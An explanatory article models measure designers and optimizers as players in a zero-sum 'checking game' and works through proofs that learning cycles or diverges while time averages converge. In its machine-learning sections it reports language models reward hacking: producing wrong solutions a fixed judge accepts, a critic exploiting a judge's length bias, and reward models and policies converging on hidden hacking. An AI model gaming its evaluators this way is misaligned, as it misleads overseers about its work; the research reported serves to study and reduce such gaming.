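# Cycling in minimax learning as a model of metric arms races

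## Measure designers and optimizers as players in a game

A metric arms race is a repeated contest over a measure. A designer sets the measure, an optimizer adapts its behaviour to score well on it, the designer revises the measure to stop the gaming, and the optimizer adapts again. Email providers and spammers have been in such a contest for decades. Machine learning researchers create similar contests deliberately by training one model to expose another's mistakes. A simple model of the contest is the two-player zero-sum game from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose outcomes depend on what others decide. In that model, simple learning rules can make the players' strategies cycle forever, even while the average of all the strategies they have tried approaches a stable solution. Whether measures and optimizers outside the model do the same is an empirical question.

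The measure can be a test set, a filter, an audit rule or a model that assigns scores. In each round, the designer revises the measure once and the optimizer adapts once. The designer wants the measure to track a true goal, as exam marks are meant to track learning. Much of the trouble arises because this goal may not appear in either player's payoff.

### Goodhart's law and its adversarial form

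Goodhart's law is that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Pressure to raise a score favours whatever raises it, including things that do nothing for the true goal, so the score becomes less informative about that goal.

The economist Charles Goodhart proposed the first version of Goodhart's law in 1975. Central banks in several countries had tried to control inflation by targeting monetary statistics that had a stable relationship to it. In most cases the relationship broke down once the statistic became a target, as *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) recounts. Marilyn Strathern wrote the popular wording in 1997.

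The law covers several different failures. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four, using G for the true goal and M for the measure:

- Regressional: M equals G plus noise, so anyone who selects for high M also selects for high noise.
- Extremal: optimization pushes the world into unusual states, where M and G no longer go together.
- Causal: someone raises M by a route that does not pass through G.
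- Adversarial: another agent, with goals of its own, breaks the link.

Only the adversarial form of Goodhart's law needs an opponent, so a measure can fail without an arms race. John_Maxwell (2019), in *The Goodhart Game*, even denies that Goodhart's law involves an adversary at all.

Manheim and Garrabrant give a small model of the adversarial form in which the harm comes from the order of moves. A regulator selects on M = G + X, where X is an error. The agent sees this choice and then picks its own measure, the product of its private goal and X. If X is noise centred on zero, the agent's measure is uncorrelated with its private goal across all possible states. But the regulator keeps only states with high M, which tend to have high X. Among those states, the agent's measure correlates with its private goal, so the regulator's selection helps the agent pursue that goal.

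In another version the regulator creates the opponent by offering a reward. In the standard example, which may be apocryphal, British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect the money. Machine learning mostly resembles this version, since the optimizer in a training run optimizes only the score.

These models stop after one exchange, but real designers can respond, and sometimes their response settles the matter. Jehiel and Newman (2009), in *Loopholes*, recall that California required motorcyclists to "wear helmets", that riders strapped the helmets to their arms, and that legislators then rewrote the law to specify heads. Lincoln Electric paid its stenographers by the keystroke until one of them began eating lunch with one hand while hitting the nearest key with the other. The company then went back to fixed wages and close supervision. Neither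 example needs a theory of cycles, because a cycle requires a fix that reopens an old loophole.

### The checking game

The smallest game with that property has two features, A and B. The designer can check only one of them, and the optimizer games one of them. The designer gets +1 if the optimizer games the feature being checked and −1 otherwise. The optimizer gets the opposite amount, so the game is zero-sum. Game theorists call it Matching Pennies. The key assumption is that the designer can't check both features at once, and so has to stop checking A to start checking B.

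A player who simply picks A or B plays a pure strategy. A player can also randomize, and a probability distribution over moves is a mixed strategy. Let p be the probability that the designer checks A and q the probability that the optimizer games A. The two match with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), and the designer's expected payoff is the chance of a match minus the chance of a mismatch, which works out to (2p − 1)(2q − 1). With u = 2p − 1 and v = 2q − 1, this is just

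uv, where u and v each lie between −1 and +1.

So u = +1 means "always check A", u = −1 means "always check B", and u = 0 means tossing a fair coin to choose between them. The same holds for v, with gaming in place of checking.

In general notation one player chooses x to make a function f(x, y) small while the other chooses y to make it large, and the problem reads

min over x, max over y, of f(x, y).

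The name minimax comes from the solution, which involves minimization in an outer loop and maximization in an inner loop (*NIPS 2016 Tutorial*, 2017). Here f is uv, the optimizer minimizes it over v, and the designer maximizes it over u.

A best response is the move that does best against the other player's current move. The designer's best response is u = +1 when v is positive and u = −1 when v is negative. The optimizer's best response is to game B when the designer leans towards A, and to game A when the designer leans towards B. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing alone. No pair of pure strategies qualifies, since one player always loses and would gain by switching. The only equilibrium is u = v = 0, where both players toss coins and neither can improve on an expected payoff of zero.

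### Four moves that lead nowhere

Now suppose the designer announces each check, and the players take turns best-responding to each other's last move. The optimizer has been gaming A when the designer starts to check it.

| Move | u | v | Designer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer checks A | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Optimizer games B | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Designer checks B | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Optimizer games A | −1 | +1 | −1 |

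The designer then checks A again, and after two rounds the players are back where they began. Each time the designer revises the check, the designer's payoff jumps from −1 to +1, the largest improvement the game allows. A designer who tests each new check on the behaviour that prompted it will correctly find, every round, that it catches all of that behaviour. The failure shows up only in a test made after the optimizer has responded, when the payoff is always −1.

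The usual yardstick for distance from equilibrium is the duality gap, the total amount the two players could gain if each switched, alone, to a best response:

Gap(x, y) = max over y′ of f(x, y′) − min over x′ of f(x′, y).

In the checking game this equals |u| + |v|, which is zero only at u = v = 0. In all four rows of the table it is 2, the maximum. A fix that raises the designer's payoff by the full two points therefore brings the pair no closer to equilibrium and only changes which player can gain by moving.

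The last iterate is the pair of strategies in force at the latest step, and the time average is the mean of all strategies so far, (u₁ + … + u_T)/T for the designer and likewise for the optimizer. Nguyen, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) compute the duality gap separately for each in *On the Convergence of Alternating Regret Matching Algorithms*, because the two gaps can differ, as they do in the checking game. If the four states last equally long, the time average over a full loop is u = v = 0, with a gap of zero, while the last iterate always has a gap of 2. A designer could use the average by keeping both checks and drawing one at random each day, but most deploy the latest version. When learning and deployment happen together, players need guarantees about their current strategies and not just about an average of past ones, as Zhang (2026) points out in *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence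 in Matrix Games with Observed Actions*.

Regret measures how much better a player would have done with the best fixed strategy in hindsight. For the designer, after T steps, it is

max over u′ of the sum of (u′v_t − u_t v_t), for t from 1 to T.

A no-regret learner is one whose average regret, this sum divided by T, tends to zero. Over a full loop of equal steps, the designer earns −1 twice and +1 twice, which totals zero. Any fixed check would also have earned zero, because the optimizer spent half the time on each feature. So the designer has zero regret while cycling, and the same calculation gives zero regret for the optimizer. Players can therefore have low regret whether their contest settles or cycles. Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in Adversarial Regularized Learning*, make this point in general and prove that, under a broad family of no-regret rules,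 play keeps returning close to its starting point in games such as this one.

The equal timing matters, though, because if the optimizer responds within an hour and the designer takes a year, the designer's payoff is near −1 almost all the time and average regret is close to 1.

In practice, learners rarely jump from one extreme to the other. Under gradient descent-ascent (GDA), one player takes a small step down the slope of the shared function and the other takes a small step up it. For the function uv, the designer's slope is v and the optimizer's is u, so with step size η the designer moves from u to u + ηv and the optimizer from v to v − ηu. Each player still reacts to the other's current position, but makes a smaller change.

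The standard solution is to randomize. A designer who announces a pure check is guaranteed no more than −1, while one who announces a coin toss is guaranteed 0. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* analyses a similar problem, in which a worker with two tasks knows better than the employer which is easier, and so puts the effort there. Leaving the worker unsure which task will earn the higher reward reduces the gaming but exposes a risk-averse worker to more risk. The checking game does not include this drawback, which is one reason to be careful about using it to justify randomizing.

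In the checking game, the designer drops a check that works because the budget does not cover both. Jehiel and Newman describe another reason. In their model, employers draw up contracts after watching a limited sample of earlier workers. If a contract deters all cheating, later employers see no sign that cheating is possible, conclude that the extra cost of deterrence is unnecessary, and offer contracts with loopholes. Workers then cheat, other employers notice, and contracts tighten again. This alternation is much like the one in the table, but it is caused by scarce information. As employers observe more workers, the share offering contracts with loopholes shrinks towards zero. In the checking game, even a perfect memory does not help the designer, because the budget still does not cover both checks. Alternation between tight and loose rules is therefore, by itself, weak evidence for the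 minimax model.

### Who plays which part

Four practices in machine learning fit the pattern, more or less closely.

| Practice | Measure designer | Optimizer | True goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAN training | Discriminator | Generator | Outputs distributed like real data |
| Adversarial training | Classifier in training | Attacker who alters inputs | Correct labels, even on altered inputs |
| Reward-model retraining | Team that updates the reward model | Language model in training | Answers that people would endorse on careful checking |
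| Benchmark revision | Authors of the test | Developers of the tested models | The underlying capability |

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, is the purest case of this game. *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014) introduced a generator network that produces samples and a discriminator network that estimates the probability that a sample came from the real data. That estimate is the measure the generator optimizes. In the simplest version the payoffs are zero-sum, and at the ideal end point the discriminator cannot tell generated samples from real ones, much as the designer in the checking game ends up tossing a coin. Both networks learn during a single training run, which is called co-training.

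In adversarial training, the classifier learns from inputs that an attacker has altered so that it misclassifies them. Each update to the classifier changes which alterations succeed.

Carefully checking whether an answer is helpful or accurate is expensive, so developers train a reward model to predict people's preferences and optimize the language model against those predictions, as OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* explains. The language model then drifts towards kinds of answer for which the predictions are unreliable, and the developers can update the reward model to track this shift. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes one method, APO, that turns this process into an explicit alternating min–max game between the two models.

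Benchmarks fit the game model least well. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) lists the ways a benchmark score loses its meaning: developers train on public data that includes the test items, report results selectively, or tune their models to raters' tastes. Benchmark designers can respond with new items. But both sides are people, they revise over months instead of milliseconds, and they often want some of the same things, so a real improvement in a developer's model is not a loss for the designers.

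### Can an adaptive opponent overcome Goodhart's law?

Some people in online discussions of AI alignment claim that Goodhart's law applies only to a static objective. If the objective is the outcome of a game against other agents who can adapt, they argue, the optimizer cannot settle into exploiting one fixed weakness. The opponents only have to keep producing examples on which the optimizer fails, even if they don't steadily improve the measure, because those failures force the optimizer to learn something general. On this view, any reasonable scheme for overseeing very capable AI systems has to involve several agents, as in debate, where models argue against each other before a judge.

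The checking game gives the claim some support. A designer who always checks A keeps earning −1, while one who keeps revising earns 0 on average if the steps are equal, so adapting does help the designer. The game cannot show whether adapting also forces the optimizer to do honest work, because the optimizer's only moves are two kinds of gaming.

The claim has drawn two objections. The first is that an adaptive opponent only moves the weakness. Someone, presumably a human, still has to evaluate or select the adversarial examples, and the optimizer can now exploit that person's blind spots instead of those in a fixed rule. The second is that such set-ups are unstable, and one adversary tends to dominate without careful guidance. Similarly, a predator with several kinds of prey can hunt one of them to extinction because its own numbers do not fall when that prey becomes scarce.

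An experiment at Google DeepMind bears on the claim and both objections. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on mathematics problems, with a weaker model judging its solutions. They never updated the judge, and they used the correct answers only to monitor training. Trained alone, the model soon learned to produce wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so reward rose while accuracy fell. The researchers then had the same model also play a critic, rewarded with the share of the judge's votes that the solver failed to win. With the critic, the judge's verdicts stayed in line with the correct answers for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent and held up as training continued, compared with peaks of 72.6 per cent without the critic and 77.3 per cent for a model rewarded directly for correct answers.

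The adaptive opponent did succeed, but only after Kenton and colleagues capped critiques at 150 words. In preliminary runs with no length limit, the critic came to dominate by exploiting the judge, which was not being updated. The judge was biased towards long texts, so the critic wrote more and more and won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training probably produces this kind of judge hacking by default.

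Two players can stop cycling and still fail to pursue the true goal. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* warns that a reward model and a language model that adapt to each other may converge on a new and better-hidden form of reward hacking.

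## Proofs that simultaneous learning cycles or diverges

In the four-move loop of the checking game, each player jumped from one extreme to the other, but players who adjust gradually don't settle either. The standard demonstration uses the function f(x, y) = xy, which is the checking game with x as the optimizer's lean towards gaming A (earlier v) and y as the designer's lean towards checking A (earlier u). The equilibrium is at x = y = 0, and the distance from it is √(x² + y²).

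### Gradient steps on xy

If both players follow GDA but adjust continuously,

dx/dt = −y and dy/dt = x.

The squared distance from the equilibrium, x² + y², then changes at the rate 2x(−y) + 2y(x), which is zero. The players therefore circle the equilibrium once every 2π units of time without getting closer to it.

Real learners move in steps. If both players move at once with step size h,

x′ = x − hy and y′ = y + hx.

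When we square these and add them, the cross terms cancel:

x′² + y′² = (1 + h²)(x² + y²).

Each step multiplies the distance from equilibrium by √(1 + h²), which is more than 1 for every step size h. The distance grows because each step follows a tangent to the circle, which leads outside it.

Suppose h = 0.1 and the players start at distance 0.1, with the designer checking A 55 per cent of the time and the optimizer gaming A and B equally. The optimizer drifts towards B, the designer follows, the optimizer drifts back to A, and the designer follows again. Each cycle takes about 63 steps and multiplies the distance by about 1.37. In the first cycle, the designer's share of checks on A stays between roughly 43 and 57 per cent. The distance reaches 1 after about 463 steps, or a little over seven cycles. By then the optimizer games B 92 per cent of the time and the designer checks B 78 per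 cent of the time, and eight steps later the designer checks only B.

Smaller steps slow the spiral but never close it.

| Step size h | Steps per turn | Growth in distance per turn | Steps from distance 0.1 to 1 | Turns from 0.1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 14 | × 4.5 | 21 | 1.5 |
| 0.1 | 63 | × 1.37 | 463 | 7.3 |
| 0.01 | 628 | × 1.03 | about 46,000 | 73 |

Someone who watched a single turn at h = 0.01 would probably take the path for a closed loop.

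In the checking game neither lean can go beyond ±1, so the spiral cannot keep growing. Suppose a player whose step would overshoot a limit stops at that limit. Whenever either player is at a limit, the pair is at least 1 away from the equilibrium, and any step that stays inside the limits increases that distance. Once a player reaches a limit, then, the pair never comes closer than 1 again. The duality gap, |x| + |y|, is never smaller than this distance, so although it started at 0.1, it now stays at 1 or above.

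Now let the players take turns, so that the designer sees the optimizer's latest move before responding:

x′ = x − hy and y′ = y + hx′.

The only change is the prime on the last x. The change in x² is (x′ − x)(x′ + x) = −hy(x′ + x), and the change in y² is likewise hx′(y′ + y). Their sum is h(x′y′ − xy), which means that

x² + y² − hxy

has the same value after the step as before it. For step sizes below 2 this equation describes an ellipse, and the path stays on it forever. With the same start and h = 0.1, a turn still takes about 63 steps, but the distance now stays between 0.098 and 0.103.

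Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras (2019), in *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent*, proved this for strategies with any number of dimensions. The last term has the opposite sign in their version because their first mover maximizes. They also point out that physicists have long used the same method, called leapfrogging, to keep planets from drifting outward in simulations of their orbits. Their proof assumes that strategies can be any real numbers, which makes no difference in the checking game as long as the ellipse fits inside the limits.

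Whether learning diverges or cycles depends on how old each player's information is. Under simultaneous steps, the optimizer adapts to a measure that the designer is already replacing, and this one-step delay drives both players away from the equilibrium. A round of a metric arms race looks more like the alternating version, as does much neural-network training. Bailey and colleagues note that programmers often update the networks in turn because they then don't have to store the old parameters. With alternating steps, the calculation gives a loop of steady size, so neither version converges. Other rules, such as the extragradient method, do move the players toward the equilibrium in this game, but they change the update itself.

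### Why the paths come back

The circle is not a peculiarity of xy or of gradient steps. GDA belongs to a family of rules called follow-the-regularized-leader. Each player keeps a score for every move, the total payoff that it would have earned so far against what the opponent actually played. The player then adopts the mixed strategy that maximizes

(total score of the strategy) − (a penalty for concentrating on few moves).

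The penalty is called the regularizer. A penalty proportional to the sum of squared probabilities gives a form of gradient descent, and one based on entropy gives multiplicative weights, in which a move's probability is proportional to the exponential of its score.

Mertikopoulos and colleagues proved their recurrence theorem for this whole family in continuous time. If a zero-sum game has a fully mixed equilibrium, meaning one in which both players give every move a positive probability, then almost every path returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often. This property is called Poincaré recurrence. The theorem holds even if the two players use different regularizers. It also extends to networks of players in which each pair plays a zero-sum game, so it can describe a designer who has to apply one measure to many optimizers.

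The proof has two ingredients, and the checking game under multiplicative weights shows both. Let a be half the amount by which checking A would have out-earned checking B so far, and let b be the same quantity for the optimizer's choice between gaming A and gaming B. In the original notation, the designer's lean is u = tanh a, the optimizer's is v = tanh b, and

da/dt = tanh b and db/dt = −tanh a.

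The first ingredient is that the flow preserves volume. The rate at which a changes depends only on b, and the rate at which b changes depends only on a. This holds in every game of this kind, because a player's scores depend on what the opponent does and not on the player's own strategy. The flow can stretch and shear a small region of starting points in the plane of a and b, but it cannot change the region's area. The region therefore cannot shrink to a point, as it would have to if all those paths converged to the same equilibrium.

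Volume preservation alone would still let the blob drift off to infinity. The second ingredient, a constant of motion, rules this out. In the checking game the constant is

(1 − u²)(1 − v²).

The first factor changes at a relative rate of −2uv and the second at +2uv, so their product stays constant. The product is 1 at the equilibrium, where both players choose with 50-50 odds, and 0 at the edge, where at least one plays a pure strategy. On a path that starts in between, the product keeps its starting value, so the path never reaches the equilibrium or the edge. The path also stays within a finite region of the plane.

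Together these facts imply recurrence. The copies of the blob at times 1, 2, 3 and so on all have the same area and lie in one finite region, so two of them must overlap, say those at times 5 and 12. Running the flow back by 5 units shows that the copy at time 7 overlaps the original blob, so some paths that started in the blob have returned to it. The same argument works for arbitrarily small blobs, which gives the theorem for almost every starting point.

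For larger games, Mertikopoulos and colleagues build the constant of motion from the equilibrium. Its rate of change depends on the difference between what the players earn now and what their equilibrium strategies would earn against the opponent's current play. The current payoffs cancel because the game is zero-sum. The equilibrium payoffs cancel because a fully mixed equilibrium strategy gives the opponent the same payoff whatever the opponent does. The scores themselves can grow without limit, so the proof uses the differences between them.

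Applied to measures, recurrence means that however often the designer and the optimizer revise, they keep returning at the same moment to nearly the same mixes of checks and gaming. The theorem doesn't limit how long a return takes. In the checking game the path is a closed loop with a fixed period, but with dozens of checks a return could take far longer than anyone would watch. A designer who never sees an old loophole reopen therefore can't conclude that the theorem doesn't apply.

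### When one measure is best

If a game has no fully mixed equilibrium, the constant of motion is no longer conserved. It decreases as long as the players give weight to moves that no equilibrium uses, and that weight shrinks toward zero. Mertikopoulos and colleagues show that the path then approaches the set of strategies that use only the remaining moves and cycles within it. A designer with ten possible checks, four of which appear in no equilibrium, would gradually stop using those four and keep cycling among the other six.

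In the extreme case, only one move survives for each player. The game then has a unique equilibrium, which is in pure strategies, and learning converges to it. Apart from trivial cases, these continuous rules converge only in this way.

A small change to the checking game shows how much it takes to get there. Suppose that checking A is cheaper, so that the designer's payoff becomes

uv + su,

with s measuring the advantage of A. The designer's slope is now v + s and the optimizer's is still u. If s is less than 1, the equilibrium is u = 0 and v = −s, which is fully mixed, and so the players cycle around it. With s = 0.5, for example, the designer's checks still average out to a coin toss while the optimizer games B three quarters of the time. If s is more than 1, the slope v + s is positive whatever the optimizer does. The designer moves steadily to checking only A, the optimizer moves to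 gaming only B, and there they stay.

The threshold for ending the cycling is high. The designer gains s by checking A and loses s by checking B, a difference of 2s, while the difference between catching the gaming and missing it is 2. Cycling stops only when A's advantage exceeds the full value of catching the optimizer. If A is only moderately better, the centre of the loop shifts but the cycling continues.

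This kind of cycling therefore needs a game in which no single measure is best. California's helmet law settled because the wording about heads was better than the old wording whatever the riders did. The modified checking game also settles, but on a worse outcome, in which the optimizer always games B and the designer never checks.

### Fixed steps, divergence and chaos

Discrete steps make multiplicative weights spiral away from equilibrium, as they do for learning on xy. In *Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games*, Cheung tracked the quantity that stays constant in continuous time and found that every discrete step changes it in the same direction. The change is proportional to the variance of the payoffs across a player's moves, and it is zero only at an equilibrium. In the checking game, the product (1 − u²)(1 − v²) therefore keeps falling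 towards zero, so from some point on at least one player is always close to a pure strategy. This happens however small the step size is, because the errors all have the same sign and accumulate.

Bailey and Piliouras proved a more general version independently in 2018. As Cheung summarizes it, their theorem covers the whole follow-the-regularized-leader family and still holds if the step size shrinks slowly. If a rule never gives any move zero probability, its path converges to the boundary, where at least one move has zero probability. Other rules in the family come arbitrarily close to the boundary infinitely often.

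Play that comes near the boundary can move away again. For games whose only equilibrium is fully mixed, and for small enough steps, Cheung shows that at least two of the probabilities repeatedly fall arbitrarily close to zero and later rise above a fixed level. So a designer could nearly abandon a check, with every reason to think it obsolete, and then need it again.

The timing of these reversals also changes. In two-by-two games such as the checking game, Bailey and Piliouras (2019), in *Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games*, studied the form of gradient descent that goes on accumulating scores after a strategy has reached its limit. After finitely many steps, there is never again a moment when both players randomize. The scores spiral outward, each turn adds about the same amount to their distance from equilibrium, and the time a turn takes is proportional to that distance. Four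 times as many steps therefore bring only about twice as many turns. Seen from outside, the designer revises the measure less and less often, which looks just like a contest that is settling down. In fact, the scores in favour of the current check have grown so large that it takes longer to overturn them. (The averages of play do converge here.)

The players in these proofs respond to average payoffs. In *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games*, Bailey, Nagarajan and Piliouras (2021) let the players draw moves at random and learn from those instead, and the players' strategies still diverged from equilibrium.

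Simultaneous steps also change the volume of the blob. On xy, each step multiplies its area by exactly 1 + h², so at h = 0.1 the area grows by 1 per cent a step and the distance between two nearby paths doubles in about 139 steps. Cheung and Piliouras (2019), in *Vortices Instead of Equilibria in MinMax Optimization*, proved that for multiplicative weights in zero-sum games, volume in the space of scores grows exponentially, by a factor of at least 1 + cε² per step. Here ε is the step size, and c depends on the game and on how close the strategies may come to the boundary. Two runs that begin with almost identical scores can therefore end up with very different ones. The time a tiny difference takes to double (the Lyapunov time) is at most of order 1/ε². Cheung and Piliouras describe this as chaos, and argue that it makes the learners' day-to-day behaviour unpredictable in a way that instability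 alone does not.

The growth can't go on forever, which gives a second proof that paths leave the interior. Each score changes by at most ε per step, so all the scores fit in a box whose volume grows only polynomially. A set of points whose volume kept growing exponentially would soon outgrow the box, so some of its points must reach the region near the boundary, where the growth estimate no longer applies. Cheung and Piliouras extend the argument to step sizes that shrink roughly like 1/√t, a common choice for keeping regret low.

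Their result that volume expands does not by itself show whether a contest will settle. It excludes only games where each player's best move is the same whatever the other does and the payoffs split into separate contributions from the two players. The modified checking game with s above 1 is not excluded, because the term uv depends on both players jointly. Volume therefore expands there too while both players still randomize, yet the path goes straight to the pure equilibrium. Expanding volume means that small differences grow along the way, but whether the players keep circling depends on the equilibrium.

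### Fictitious play

The study of learning in zero-sum games began with a much cruder rule called fictitious play, in which each player counts how often the opponent has made each move and best-responds to those frequencies. G. W. Brown described it in a RAND report of 1949 and published it in 1951. Robinson (1951), in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game*, proved that in every zero-sum game the frequencies approach the set of equilibria. Fictitious play is follow-the-regularized-leader without the regularizer, so the players never randomize and always play whichever move has the best score.

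In the checking game, the frequencies of the moves can converge even though the moves themselves don't. The designer checks whichever feature the optimizer has gamed more often, and the optimizer games whichever feature the designer has checked less often. Both start with feature A, move at the same time, and repeat their last move when the counts are tied.

| Designer checks | For this many steps | Share of all checks so far that went to A |
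|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 100% |
| B | 10 | 23% |
| A | 18 | 68% |
| B | 26 | 37% |
| A | 34 | 60% |

The share converges to one half, as Robinson's theorem implies. The designer still uses either A or B alone on any given day, and each time stays with the chosen check longer before switching.

In Brown's own version of fictitious play, the players moved alternately. According to *Brown's Original Fictitious Play*, he mentioned simultaneous moves only as a minor variant, though most later work has studied them.

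Robinson's proof implies only a very slow rate of convergence, and the true rate remained unknown for decades. In continuous time, the gap shrinks like 1/T, as *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (2026) recounts. For the discrete rule, Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that it shrinks like t^(−1/2), which is about what the table shows. Daskalakis and Pan found a first counterexample in *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play* (2014), but it relied on breaking ties in the most damaging way at every step. Wang avoided this reliance in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (2025), using a game with ten possible moves per player in which no ties occur after the first step and the gap shrinks only like t^(−1/3).

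Fictitious play can converge at an arbitrarily slow polynomial rate, depending on the game. In *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026) constructed, for every whole number k ≥ 2, a game with (k + 1)² − 5 moves per player in which the gap shrinks like t^(−1/k). They checked the proof by computer. The construction starts from rock-paper-scissors and repeatedly embeds the current game in a larger one. The players follow the smaller game's path for long stretches, and after each stretch the added moves reset the relative scores so that another can begin. At k = 8, each player has 76 moves, and halving the gap takes 256 times as many steps. A designer who relies on long-run frequencies could therefore wait a very long time, even in a game with a modest number of possible checks.

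Robinson's theorem also allows the frequencies to keep moving when a game has many equilibria. *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point* (Moon, 2026) gives an example in which one player chooses between two moves, and the opponent has two matching moves plus a safe option with the same payoff whatever the first player does. In a checking game, the designer checks A or B, and the optimizer games A, games B or takes the safe option. Gaming has such a low payoff against a reasonably balanced designer that any mix with between 25 and 75 per cent of checks on A is an equilibrium strategy. Moon proves that in games like this one, if the designer starts without prior beliefs, the designer's frequencies cannot converge to any single mix, however ties are broken. They approach the range of equilibrium mixes but keep moving, even though the optimizer's frequencies converge to the safe option.

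## What the time average of play guarantees

Strategies that circle or spiral forever can still have a time average that approaches equilibrium. This happens whenever both players have low regret, and the proof is short.

### From regret to the duality gap

Take a zero-sum game in which one player chooses x to make f small and the other chooses y to make it large. Let x_t and y_t be their strategies at step t, and let x̄ and ȳ be the averages of those strategies over T steps. The maximizer's regret is

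max over y′ of Σ f(x_t, y′) − Σ f(x_t, y_t),

and the minimizer's regret is

Σ f(x_t, y_t) − min over x′ of Σ f(x′, y_t),

where each sum runs from t = 1 to T. When we add the two, Σ f(x_t, y_t) cancels, because whatever one player earned the other lost. Expected payoffs are also linear in each player's probabilities, so Σ f(x_t, y′) equals T f(x̄, y′), and Σ f(x′, y_t) equals T f(x′, ȳ). Dividing by T gives

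(sum of the two regrets)/T = max over y′ of f(x̄, y′) − min over x′ of f(x′, ȳ),

and the right-hand side is the duality gap of the averaged strategies. Orabona (2019), in *Online Learning*, proves a more general version for functions that are convex in x and concave in y. There the gap is at most the sum of the average regrets and may be smaller.

Freund and Schapire used this kind of argument in *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting* (1996) to give a short new proof of von Neumann's minimax theorem, which implies that players who can randomize lose nothing by committing to their odds first. Researchers usually cite the later journal paper, *Adaptive Game Playing Using Multiplicative Weights* (1999), for the link between regret and equilibrium. According to Orabona, game theorists call the result a folk theorem because they already knew versions of it in the 1950s but nobody had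 published it.

The proof makes no assumption about the path of play, but it does assume that the payoffs sum to zero and stay fixed. *Online Learning in Periodic Zero-Sum Games* (2021) gives examples of games with periodically changing payoffs in which the time averages do not converge to the equilibrium.

### Ten thousand steps of the checking game

Suppose both players in the checking game use multiplicative weights. The designer's weight on each check is then exp(η × that check's total payoff so far), where η is the step size. In *Playing games with the exponentially weighted forecaster*, Koehler (2026) bounds the regret of this kind of rule by tracking the logarithm of the total weight.

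With two checks, the logarithm starts at ln 2. In each step it rises by at most η times the designer's expected payoff plus η²/2, by a standard inequality for quantities between −1 and +1. At the end it is at least η times the total payoff of the best check, since the total weight cannot be less than that check's own weight. Putting these together,

regret ≤ (ln 2)/η + ηT/2.

Setting η = √(2 ln 2/T) minimizes the right-hand side, giving √(2T ln 2). The same bound holds for the optimizer. For T = 10,000, each player's total regret is at most about 118, or 0.012 per step, so the duality gap of the time-averaged strategies is at most about 0.024.

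Quadrupling the number of steps halves this bound, and adding more moves raises it only a little. With 1,000 possible checks and 1,000 ways of gaming, and payoffs still between −1 and +1, the gap after 10,000 steps is at most about 0.074. Fictitious play can converge far more slowly, even in smaller games.

Multiplicative weights uses the payoff that each check would have earned, including checks that nobody ran, and a designer may not have that information. If players see only the payoff of the move they made, other standard algorithms still shrink the gap of the averages in proportion to 1/√T, as Hait, Li and colleagues (2026) explain.

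The calculation above assumes that both players start at 50-50, which is the equilibrium in this game, so neither would ever change strategy. If the designer instead starts by checking A 55 per cent of the time, the bound on the gap barely changes, but play circles the equilibrium between 18 and 19 times in 10,000 steps. The gap of the current strategies grows from 0.1 to about 0.28, while the gap of the average strategies falls to about 0.003.

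A longer run, with the best step size for its length, tightens the guarantee for the average but does not keep play closer to equilibrium. Near the equilibrium, each step multiplies the distance from it by about √(1 + η²), just as gradient steps do on xy. Since the best step size has η² = 2 ln 2/T, a full run of T steps roughly doubles the distance, whatever T is.

Low regret and divergence can follow from the same calculation. The usual analysis of multiplicative weights puts an upper bound on how fast the players' relative entropy from the equilibrium (a measure of distance between probability distributions) can grow. In *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games*, Bailey and Piliouras (2018) proved divergence by bounding the same growth from below and showing that it is never negative.

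If nobody knows in advance how long the contest will last, the designer cannot tune η to it. With a fixed η, the bound on average regret never falls below η/2. But Bailey and Piliouras proved in their 2019 paper that in two-by-two games such as this one, gradient descent's regret grows only like √T even with a fixed step size, so the averages converge to equilibrium.

### A draw from the archive

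A designer can use the average without computing it. For each new case, the designer picks a past step at random and applies the measure used at that step. If 60 per cent of past checks were on A, the optimizer faces a check on A with probability 0.6, exactly as under the averaged strategy. The designer has to store old measures, but never more than T of them, however many measures are possible.

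The optimizer's average is a population of its past policies, so testing a new measure against that average tests it on policies from the whole history, not just the latest one.

Poker programs rely on averages of this kind. Counterfactual regret minimization (CFR) learns by playing against itself. *Single Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2019) explains that in most variants the average strategy converges but the latest one does not. Burch, Moravcik and Schmid recall in *Revisiting CFR+ and Alternating Updates* (2018) that researchers used a variant called CFR+ to essentially solve heads-up limit Texas hold'em, a two-player form of poker. CFR+ gives the strategy from iteration t a weight of t in the average, so early strategies count for less (*Solving Imperfect-Information Games via Discounted Regret Minimization*, 2018).

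### Announced and hidden checks

A random draw protects the designer only if the optimizer cannot see the result before moving. In the checking game, an optimizer who knows the designer's lean u will choose v to bring the designer's payoff uv down to −|u|.

| What the optimizer knows before moving | Designer's average payoff |
|---|---|
| The check that the designer chose | −1 |
| The check that a coin toss picked | −1 |
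| Only that a coin toss picks the check | 0 |

If the designer announces every revision and the optimizer moves second, the optimizer always games the unchecked feature and the designer gets −1 every round. Choosing which feature to check by coin toss makes no difference if the designer publishes the result before the optimizer moves. If the result stays hidden until after the move, whichever feature the optimizer games is checked half the time, so the designer gets ½(+1) + ½(−1) = 0 on average.

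The designer can safely publish the odds because, as Orabona notes, announcing an equilibrium strategy does not worsen a player's expected payoff. The textbook chapter *Two-person zero-sum games* points out that moving first is usually a disadvantage only when players cannot randomize.

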